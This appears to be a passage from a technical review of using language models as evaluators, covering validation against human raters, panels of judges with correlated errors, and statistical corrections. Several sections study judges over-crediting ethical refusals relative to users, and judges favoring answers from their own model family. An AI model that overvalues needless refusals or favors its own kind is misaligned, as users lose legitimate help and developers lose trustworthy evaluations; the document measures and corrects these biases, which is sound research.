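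The original test works only if the same annotators label all the items, which rarely happens with crowd workers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the judge's label, and measure how agreement changes. With R as the agreement score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the judge passes if the data reliably show that

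R_mixed > R_human − 0.1 × (1 − R_human)

The judge may therefore increase disagreement by up to a tenth. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges given a standard prompt that asks for reasoning passed in 35% of the combinations of dataset and model tested, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The result depended mainly on the dataset. All the judges passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set of persuasion ratings.

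A judge can also pass when all raters are taken together but fail for some groups of them. Omar and colleagues used conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the ratings. When they tested each group separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. Failing means only that the data didn't show the judge to be good enough. Agreement among all the raters was also just 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test.

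## Checking an evaluator against several other models

Comparing a judge with people requires expensive human labels, so many developers compare it with other models instead. A multi-reference check compares one evaluator's verdicts with those of several other models, or pools all the verdicts in a panel. If a developer's judge prefers a refusal to a frank answer about Xanax and alcohol, the developer could ask eight more models and go with the majority. It could instead treat disagreement only as a warning and send the pair to a person. Or it could have several models write their own answers and give these to the judge as references.

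All of these methods can catch a mistake that only one model makes, but they help much less with a preference the models share.

### Three small judges in place of GPT-4

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a panel called PoLL at a time when most developers used GPT-4 as their only judge. The panel combined three smaller models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. Each model judged separately, and the panel took the majority verdict when answers were marked correct or incorrect. For responses to open-ended requests from Chatbot Arena, which the models scored from 1 to 5, it took the average score because three judges often produced no clear majority.

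The table shows the kappa between each judge and human annotators on three sets of factual questions. The judges and the annotators all had a reference answer.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| PoLL | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

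The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo. But pooling explains only a small part of its lead, because Haiku alone came within 0.014 of the panel on two sets and beat it on the third. Verga and colleagues also suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of matching answers to the reference, and a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

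On Chatbot Arena requests, the panel's ranking of models had a Kendall correlation of 0.778 with the site's ranking, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's. These values are consistent with a list of nine models, which would mean that the panel ordered 32 of the 36 pairs the same way as the site, and GPT-4 ordered 30 the same way.

The researchers had better evidence that the panel treated models more evenly. On two sets of harder questions, which take several searches to answer, they compared the accuracy each judge gave various models with the accuracy people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, which scored some models higher than people did and others lower. The judges are all out of date, but the main argument for panels is still that the quirks of several different models should cancel out.

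### How many votes a panel is worth

The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine. But if all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

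Real panels fall between these extremes. To find out where, record each judge's error on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's errors have a variance of v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

[k × v + k(k − 1) × φv] / k² = (v / k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the judges taken one at a time and the second from the pairs. A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent judges the panel is worth:

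n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if φ, the mean correlation between them, is 0, and one vote if it is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. The first five judges alone are worth just under 2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / φ, or about 2.6.

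The formula, known from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. The correlations between Kohli's nine judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that drops the assumption gave 2.16.

### Nine judges and twenty-one

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tests used three datasets of language inference. In two of them (MNLI and SNLI), the judge classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it chooses between two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if its answer differed from the most common human label. A fourth test used answer pairs from RewardBench. Each test had 1,000 items.

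| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates, including higher ones on harder items, but voted independently. On the three inference datasets, the real panel scored 8 to 22 points below the simulated one. The real panel also never clearly beat its best member, although a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which member that was.

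The judges were wrong on the same items far more often than chance would predict. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label, so 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

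More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried Dawid-Skene, a standard 1979 method that estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and a method that gives more accurate judges more weight. The best result from these two closed 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. A third method, which weights judges by their correlations, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

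Some of this correlation could come from the items rather than the judges. Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided the human annotators, and several judges can reasonably disagree with a narrow majority on a close item. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. A more important limit is that the tests mostly covered language inference, and none covered how cautious or long an answer should be. Cao and colleagues found that judges differ more in how much weight they give each quality than in how they assess it, so their votes on caution and length might be less correlated.

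A larger panel was worth about the same. For *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 12,726 product descriptions at Amazon and had 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, check whether each description supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family, 0.34 across families and 0.36 overall, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

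Varying the model raised accuracy more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat all its members, with 95.2% accuracy against 92.1% for the best configuration. But the comparison is biased toward the panel. The program that generated each description also labeled it, and the researchers accepted that label as correct whenever a majority of the panel agreed with it. A single judge that correctly disagreed would then be marked wrong. An audit suggested that about 2% of the accepted labels were wrong, which would lower the panel's accuracy to around 93%.

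### When every judge leans the same way

For a value-laden axis, the correlation between errors is only part of the problem. A judge's verdict can be written as the sum of three parts:

Verdict = human view + shared offset + private error

The shared offset is a lean that all the judges have in common, such as leniency toward refusals. The private error is whatever belongs to one judge, including both noise and its own tastes. Averaging k judges gives

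Average verdict = human view + shared offset + average private error

Adding judges to a panel reduces the effect of their private errors but leaves their shared offset unchanged. If the offset is s and the private errors are independent with variance v, the expected squared distance between a panel of k judges and people is s² + v / k. With an offset of 20 points and private errors of about 10, a single judge is typically 22.4 points from people and a panel of nine is 20.3 points away, and the typical distance stays above 20 points however many judges are added.

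In Pasch's results, ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, so a panel of the two would average 29%, against 8% for users. Part of that gap arises because the judges call ties less often than users do, but averaging doesn't remove this part either, since both judges do it.

A majority vote can even increase the divergence from people. Suppose people prefer the more cautious answer in 45% of pairs, and each of nine judges independently has a 60% chance of preferring it in any pair. The majority of the nine will prefer it 73% of the time, which is 28 points more often than people do, compared with 15 points for a single judge. Combining independent votes strengthens the preference the judges share, which makes a panel more accurate when its members are usually right but here makes it more consistently cautious.

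The effective number of votes can entirely miss a bias that all the judges share, because it is based on correlations, which measure only how errors vary around their average. If nine judges overrated every refusal by exactly 20 points and their other errors were independent, they would still count as nine full votes on a set made up only of refusals.

In practice, judges probably share only part of their bias. On plainly harmful requests, Wedgwood and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each differed from people by about 6 points, but they found no gap for Gemini 3 Flash. If Gemini's gap was zero, averaging the three would leave a gap of about 4 points, smaller than Claude's but larger than Gemini's. A developer who wanted to match people on these requests would do better to use Gemini alone, but would need human verdicts to know that.

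### Estimating what the judges share

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove shared influences with statistics. Their method treats each score as a mixture of true quality and one or more confounders, which are hidden influences such as a taste for long answers. In its simplest form, the model is

Score from judge j = aⱼ × quality + cⱼ × confounder + private error

CARE infers both quality and the confounder from how the judges' scores vary together, since neither can be observed directly. If quality affects all nine judges and length affects only four, the scores of those four will rise and fall together more than quality alone can explain. The method first separates direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. It then selects one hidden factor as quality and combines the judges' scores according to how strongly each reflects it.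 A second version handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences.

Across 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced the error of the combined verdict by up to 26.8% compared with existing pooling methods. Kohli argues that methods of this kind face the same limit as the others, because the correlations extend across model families, but didn't test CARE. The two papers' percentages also measure different things. If CARE's best result carried over to MNLI, the panel's error would fall from 28% to about 20%, closing a third of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

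CARE may misidentify quality on value-laden axes. By default, it assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. That is reasonable for a mixture of good and bad answers. But if the answers are all accurate and differ mainly in caution, the strongest shared influence could be a tendency to score cautious answers higher. CARE would then treat caution as quality and give more weight to the judges that favor it most. Zhao and colleagues recognize that the assumption can fail and suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor. CARE also cannot detect an offset that is the same for every answer, because it works from variation in the scores.

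### Detecting a quirk of one model family

A multi-reference check is better at showing that one judge differs from the rest. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used one to test whether judges favor answers from their own model family. It covered four families of models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. All four judged every pairing of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

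How much more support a judge gives its own family than other families depends on the quality of the answers as well as the judge's bias. By this measure, Qwen's judge favored its own family by 16 points and Yi's didn't favor its own at all. But Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst, so an impartial judge would also have favored Qwen.

The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. The table shows the average support for each family's answers, where 50% is an even split. Differences were calculated before rounding.

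| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four families had an advantage with their own judge, averaging 6.7 points. The advantage didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for which answer two human annotators had preferred. It may partly reflect familiarity. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token in their own family's text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity was the cause, because something else could make a text both more predictable and more appealing.

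The choice of judges also changed the outcome in 18.5% of comparisons when a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates was used instead of a balanced panel of all four families. Favoritism may not explain all of these changes. When the answers swapped places, the judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases. The researchers scored each reversal as a tie, so many results were probably close enough to change for other reasons. The models also date from 2024.

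A developer could use the same design to test for leniency toward refusals, by showing several judges the same refusals and checking whether one favors them more than the others do. But the comparison can only show how a judge differs from the rest of the panel. If all the judges were 20 points too lenient, subtracting one judge's figure from another's would cancel the error. The judge that differs from the others may even be the one closest to human judgments, as Gemini would be on harmful requests in a panel with Claude and GPT-5.1.

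### Sending split cases to people

A panel can also help a developer decide which verdicts people should check. In *SynthAVE*, the panel was much more accurate when more of its judges agreed.

| Judges agreeing with the majority verdict | Products | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 172 | 65.1% |
| 50% to 70% | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 70% to 85% | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| Over 85% | 9,958 | 98.8% |

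The first two rows contain 11% of the products and about half of the panel's errors. A reviewer who has time to check only one product in nine would find far more errors by checking these than by checking a random selection.

Scarinci and colleagues used a slightly different rule, sending an expert the 1,416 products for which the panel's majority contradicted the original label. They also had an expert audit 400 of the products for which the majority and the label agreed, and the expert overturned 12. None of the 12 was among the 100 unanimous cases in the audit, but 100 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 3%.

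Unanimity was less reliable in Kohli's data, where unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Splits were also too common to be a useful filter. At least one judge dissented on 681 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so a developer who sent every split to a person would have needed human review for about two-thirds of the dataset.

When models split on a question of value, choosing between the answers may involve a trade-off, as when Cao and colleagues' 21 model judges divided 10 to 11 over advice on home workouts. People may well divide over the same pair, so one reviewer isn't enough to settle which answer is better. But splits among models are a poor guide to where people disagree. Kohli found a correlation of only 0.30 between how divided the panel was on an item and how divided the human annotators were.

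A shared offset is most likely to go unnoticed in unanimous verdicts, because this method never sends them to people for review. A developer therefore needs to have people check a sample of those too, as Scarinci and colleagues did, with enough refusals, hedged answers and long answers in it. If people reversed 30 of 100 unanimous verdicts that favored a refusal but only 5 of 100 other unanimous verdicts, the models on the panel would probably share a bias toward refusals.

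### Giving the judge reference answers

Other models can also supply reference answers instead of votes. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models compare pairs of answers, using an answer from GPT-4o as a reference. The prompt included instructions for using the reference, such as checking facts against it and marking down material that goes beyond it. Average agreement with human preferences on five datasets rose from 72.3% with a basic prompt to 79.1%. Part of the gain came from better instructions, since a similar prompt without a reference reached 73.7%.

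Weaker judges gained most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. References from people may help stronger judges more. An expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the researchers chose those 23 because GPT-4o had judged the comparisons wrongly, so the rewrites were unlikely to lower its score.

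Using several references instead of one improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers had each judge compare the same two answers several times, each time with a reference from a different leading model, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Apparently, one good reference contains most of the facts a judge is missing, and the others largely repeat them.

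References also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. The judges agreed more with people on these datasets too, but the tests mostly involved following instructions correctly, and the researchers left out some task categories as too subjective. When a judgment depends on values, a reference could also pass on the preferences of the model that wrote it. If GPT-4o's answer about Xanax and alcohol is a refusal, a judge that looks for the closest match will favor the refusal, and so will every other judge that sees the same reference. Five references from models with the same preferences would have much the same effect.

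A developer could instead supply a frank answer written by a pharmacist, but the judge might not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to mark answers by the reference alone. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference contradicted facts it had learned in training. More forceful instructions reduced the drop from 49 points to 34, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.

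GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on any of the four datasets, so newer judges may follow references much more closely. But Lee and colleagues created only conflicts about facts. Neither study tested whether a judge that favors refusals would accept a reference that answers the question.

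## Correcting an evaluator one axis at a time

Human labels can reveal a preference that a panel of models can't, because all its members share it. A developer can also use these labels to correct a judge's verdicts for one named quality at a time, which is called axis-specific calibration. This changes how the verdicts are used but not the judge itself, like subtracting two kilos from the reading of a bathroom scale that is known to read two kilos too heavy.

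The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the human reference, meaning which people will judge and what question they will answer.
2. Name the axes to correct, such as ethical refusals or length.
3. Measure each axis on every answer. A program can count words, but refusals and hedges need a classifier or a judge model, and someone should check a sample of its labels by hand.
4. Collect human verdicts on pairs that differ along the axis. A random sample may contain too few of them. In Pasch's Chatbot Arena data, ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the answers.
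5. Fit the correction by estimating how much more or less the judge credits the quality than people do.
6. Test the corrected verdicts on human labels that played no part in the fitting.
7. Repeat the process when the judge, its prompt or the answers change.

### A correction for ethical refusals

Pasch's figures for GPT-4o and Chatbot Arena users are enough for a crude version of step 5. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, so a developer can add or subtract a correction without getting a probability below 0% or above 100%.

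| | Users | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals, wins / losses | 8 / 51 | 31 / 50 |
| Log-odds | −1.85 | −0.48 |
| Ordinary answers, wins / losses | 36 / 33 | 46 / 44 |
| Log-odds | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Refusals relative to ordinary answers | −1.94 | −0.52 |

The correction is the difference between the two figures in the last row, −1.94 − (−0.52), or −1.42:

Corrected log-odds for A = judge's log-odds for A − 1.42 × d

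Here d is +1 if only A is an ethical refusal, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. If GPT-4o gives a refusal a 50% chance of being the better answer, the log-odds are 0, and the correction lowers them to −1.42, a chance of about 20%. An 80% chance drops to 49%, so the corrected judge picks a refusal only when GPT-4o's odds for the refusal are more than about four to one.

This version ignores ties, although users called a tie in 41% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal. In the earlier example, a judge shares the users' preferences but avoids ties, so refusals win 19% of its comparisons and lose 62%. Its log-odds would be −1.18, and the same arithmetic would give it an unnecessary correction of about −0.67. Nearly half of GPT-4o's correction could therefore come from its tendency to avoid ties.

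The crude version also applies the same correction to every request. GPT-4o might be far too lenient toward a refusal to write a rude limerick and not lenient at all toward a refusal to explain how to poison someone. The opposing answer matters too, because we learn less about a refusal when it loses to an excellent answer than when it loses to a useless one. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that people dislike direct refusals most, so a single number will be too mild for those and too harsh for refusals that include an explanation.

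### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for a single axis concerns length. AlpacaEval originally made no allowance for length because its creators had found that people favored long answers too, but the leaderboard proved easy to game with longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline model's.

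They first fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, separately for each model:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(q + φ × tanh(L / s) + t)

Here q is the gap in quality between the model and the baseline, L is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference in length. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the judge, and t allows for some requests being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so additional length has less and less effect. The effect reaches 76% of its maximum when the answer is one standard deviation longer, and 96% when it is two standard deviations longer.

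The second step is to set L to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a model has a q of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and its answers are all two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Leaving out t, its total is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.37, which gives a win rate of 59%. With L at zero, its total is −0.4 and its win rate is 40%.

The length correction made the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate still rose from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with detailed ones, which may be fair, since detailed answers can be better.

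The corrected ranking also came closer to people's. Its correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain a gain of this size (p = 0.07). The correlation compares rankings of whole models, so it doesn't show that the corrected judge agrees with people about individual answers.

The regression uses no human labels, so it removes the whole effect of length on the judge, including any part that people share. If long answers win because they contain more information, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues, the correction also removes credit for that information, which many readers want.

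### Correcting only the difference from people

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that a correction should be relative to human preferences. If people and a judge both like detail, removing the judge's liking for it would widen the gap between them. Their method, Bridge, therefore estimates how the judge's preferences differ from people's:

Judge's score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

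The human score is latent, meaning that we observe only the verdicts that follow from it. Each x measures a quality of the answer, such as its length, and each γ measures how much more the judge credits that quality than people do. A negative γ means the judge credits it less. The constant β allows the judge's scores to be more spread out than people's.

Bridge uses cutoffs to turn scores into verdicts. In a pairwise comparison, a score below the lower cutoff favors answer A, a score above the upper one favors B, and a score between them makes a tie more likely. People and the judge have separate cutoffs, so Bridge can bring a judge that avoids ties into line with people who call many, which the crude correction for refusals couldn't do.

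The fitting takes three steps:

1. Find the probability of each verdict, either from the probabilities the judge model assigns to its possible replies or by asking it the same question many times. Maia Polo and colleagues asked 50 times.
2. Convert these probabilities into a judge's score for each item.
3. Rearrange the equation to give the human score, (judge's score − Σγx) / β, and find the values of β, γ and the human cutoffs that best fit a set of human verdicts.

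Suppose β is 1 and γ for length is −0.5. If the judge scores a pair 0.2 in favor of B, and B is one unit longer, the estimated human score is 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7. The correction moves the verdict toward the longer answer because this judge gives length less weight than people do.

Bridge also tests whether each discrepancy could be due to chance. It divides the estimate of γ by its standard error and converts the result into a p-value. With 40 qualities and the usual 5% threshold, about two would pass by chance, so the researchers applied a standard adjustment that limits the share of false discoveries.

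The researchers tried six judges on 5,000 Chatbot Arena requests. They started with 47 measured qualities and merged those that rose and fell together. Three discrepancies passed the test for every judge.

| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
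| Prometheus 2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

All six judges credited length less than people did. The same was true on BigGen Bench, where people had scored single answers against detailed rubrics. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that this contradicts the assumption behind length-controlled AlpacaEval, and that AlpacaEval's own judge, GPT-4 Turbo, shows the same pattern. They attribute the conflict to the fact that Bridge compares verdicts on individual answers, while AlpacaEval compares whole models.

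When a judge scores two answers equally, people tend to prefer the longer one. The judge may undervalue length, or it may be noisy and miss other merits that longer answers happen to have more of. The table gives some support to the second explanation. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, has the largest length discrepancy and GPT-4.1 the smallest, and the ratio between the length and creativity figures is nearly the same for every judge. Noise would produce this pattern, because every γ grows as a judge's score becomes less predictive of human verdicts. A shared preference that each judge expresses on a different scale would also produce it. In either case the discrepancies are associations, so a developer shouldn't conclude from them that lengthening an answer would please people.

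With only 20 to 320 labels, Bridge matched or beat the raw judges and a simpler regression on accuracy, calibration and predicting the spread of human verdicts. These tests left out the x terms, which represent the measured qualities. Adding them can improve predictions further, but the researchers report that the biggest improvements come from β and the cutoffs. Much of the gap between these judges and people was therefore in how strongly the judges expressed a preference and how often they called ties, which correcting for a named axis would not fix.

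In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also found a simple rescaling effective, in their case for a judge meant to predict what share of a population would prefer each answer. Dividing the log-odds of Gemma 2 9B by a single fitted number cut its mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.084 without changing which answers it preferred. Fine-tuning it on 50,000 pairs with one label each lowered the error to 0.076, while fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each lowered it only to 0.097. This suggests that a labeling budget is better spread over many pairs, though the two versions also used different training methods. All the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing random personas, so the study shows how to match a spread of simulated opinion but doesn't show that the result matches people.

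### Reweighting a judge's readings

Cao and colleagues corrected many axes at once. They kept each judge's readings of the 87 attributes but fitted the weights to reference labels instead of the judge's own verdicts, separately for each of their 17 datasets. Most of those labels were human preferences, and the rest came from benchmarks or other models. The fitting excluded a quarter of each dataset.

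On these held-out pairs, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset, RM-Bench, inflates the average gain, which is 3.99 points without it. In the RM-Bench sample, the correct answer was plain and the wrong one elaborately formatted, so the longer answer was correct only 3.8% of the time. A formula could do well there by learning to pick the plain answer, and average agreement on that sample rose from 65% to 94%.

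The right weights also depended on the source of the labels. Verbosity was associated with preferred answers in a dataset labeled by a model, but with rejected answers in a dataset whose labels came from a benchmark.

Reweighting made some strong judges worse. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that largely depend on correctness, Kimi K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The formula uses only the 87 readings, not the judge's overall verdict, so it discards whatever reasoning led Kimi to the right answer. Fitting the formula also meant estimating 87 weights from 463 training pairs. For a judge that already checks facts well, it would be safer to keep the overall verdict in the formula and correct it only on the value-laden axes.

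Cao and colleagues compared reweighting with fine-tuning and rubric prompting on four judges. For fine-tuning, they trained the judge model itself on the labels. For rubric prompting, they listed the six attributes with the largest fitted weights as criteria in the judge's prompt and left the judge to balance them. The table shows the percentage of held-out verdicts that matched the reference. Label counts are per dataset, so 32 means 544 labels in total and 256 means 4,352.

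| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Reweighting, 32 labels | 66.02 | 67.21 | 69.96 | 66.67 |
| Reweighting, 64 labels | 65.98 | 67.83 | 70.55 | 68.35 |
| Reweighting, 128 labels | 66.72 | 68.24 | 71.87 | 68.98 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
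| Rubric prompting, six criteria | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. With all the labels, a median of about 2,100 per dataset, fine-tuning won on three of the four. Reweighting is therefore better when labels are scarce, but 32 per dataset were too few for Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 4 Scout, which did slightly better with no correction.

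The six-attribute version kept most of the benefit of the full one and would be much cheaper to run. Reading 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests for every pair of answers, while six attributes take 12. (The researchers did use all the labels to choose the six.)

Rubric prompting improved every judge by 1.2 to 3.0 points, but it gave less control, because naming a criterion in a prompt doesn't set how much weight the judge gives it. On Qwen3.5-4B, rubric prompting raised agreement with the reference but moved the judge's fitted weights slightly further from the ones that best matched the reference.

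### Telling the judge what to value

Writing instructions still takes far less work than collecting labels. But recent experiments on safety show that judges only partly follow instructions such as "don't give extra credit for refusing", so a developer who writes one may still need the regression.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a written definition of safety, had them label requests as safe or unsafe, and then changed the definition. One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a risky subject unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

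Removing the definition changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The judges seem to have applied a standard learned in training that happened to resemble the original definition, so high agreement with people on a test like this doesn't show that a judge is using its instructions.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar definition when it didn't compete with that standard. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most made no mistakes. A few struggled, including the Claude models, which misjudged some requests that were harmful by ordinary standards but had nothing to do with sport. The most useful result for developers came from changing the labels. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, so they had evidently understood the definitions, although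 they still changed too few.

A prompt can correct a judge's perception by giving it a fact it lacks, but changing its prioritization, or the standard it applies, is harder. In a separate test with recent slang and events, explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on average.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found much larger effects. Their judges read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether each agent had behaved safely. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, and nearly all the changes were in the intended direction.

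The two results probably differ because the studies used different cases and asked for different kinds of change. Weng and colleagues deliberately sampled many ambiguous records, which human annotators had labeled differently under strict and lenient standards, so a large share of the verdicts ought to have changed. Their policies also kept the same categories of risk and only moved the threshold. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to call something safe that they had been trained to call unsafe, or the reverse. A judge may follow an instruction to be more lenient much more readily than an instruction to treat a previously unsafe subject as safe.

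The wording of an instruction can also affect verdicts. When Weng and colleagues reworded a policy without changing its meaning, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond the number that change when the same prompt runs twice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they tried, showed no such excess. With the smaller judges, a developer who rewrites a prompt to correct one bias may also change verdicts simply by changing the wording.

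Both studies concern labels of safe and unsafe, and neither had judges choose between a refusal and a helpful answer. They still suggest trying a prompt first and counting how many verdicts change on pairs where people's preferences are known. Neutral wording may help, because "Which reply contains the information requested?" depends less on the judge's own standard of safety than "Which reply is more appropriate?" A fitted correction can then address the remaining gap, because it adjusts the verdicts afterwards and works even if the judge doesn't follow the prompt.

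### Correcting an average

A developer who only needs to know how often one model beats another doesn't have to correct each verdict. A method called prediction-powered inference combines many verdicts from a judge with a small random sample that people have also judged:

Estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose a judge prefers model X in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People rate 400 of these and prefer X in 50%, while the judge prefers X in 59% of the same 400. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 50 + (60 − 59), or 51%. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of the judge's averages. This works for a bias toward refusals, length or anything else, without having to identify the bias first.

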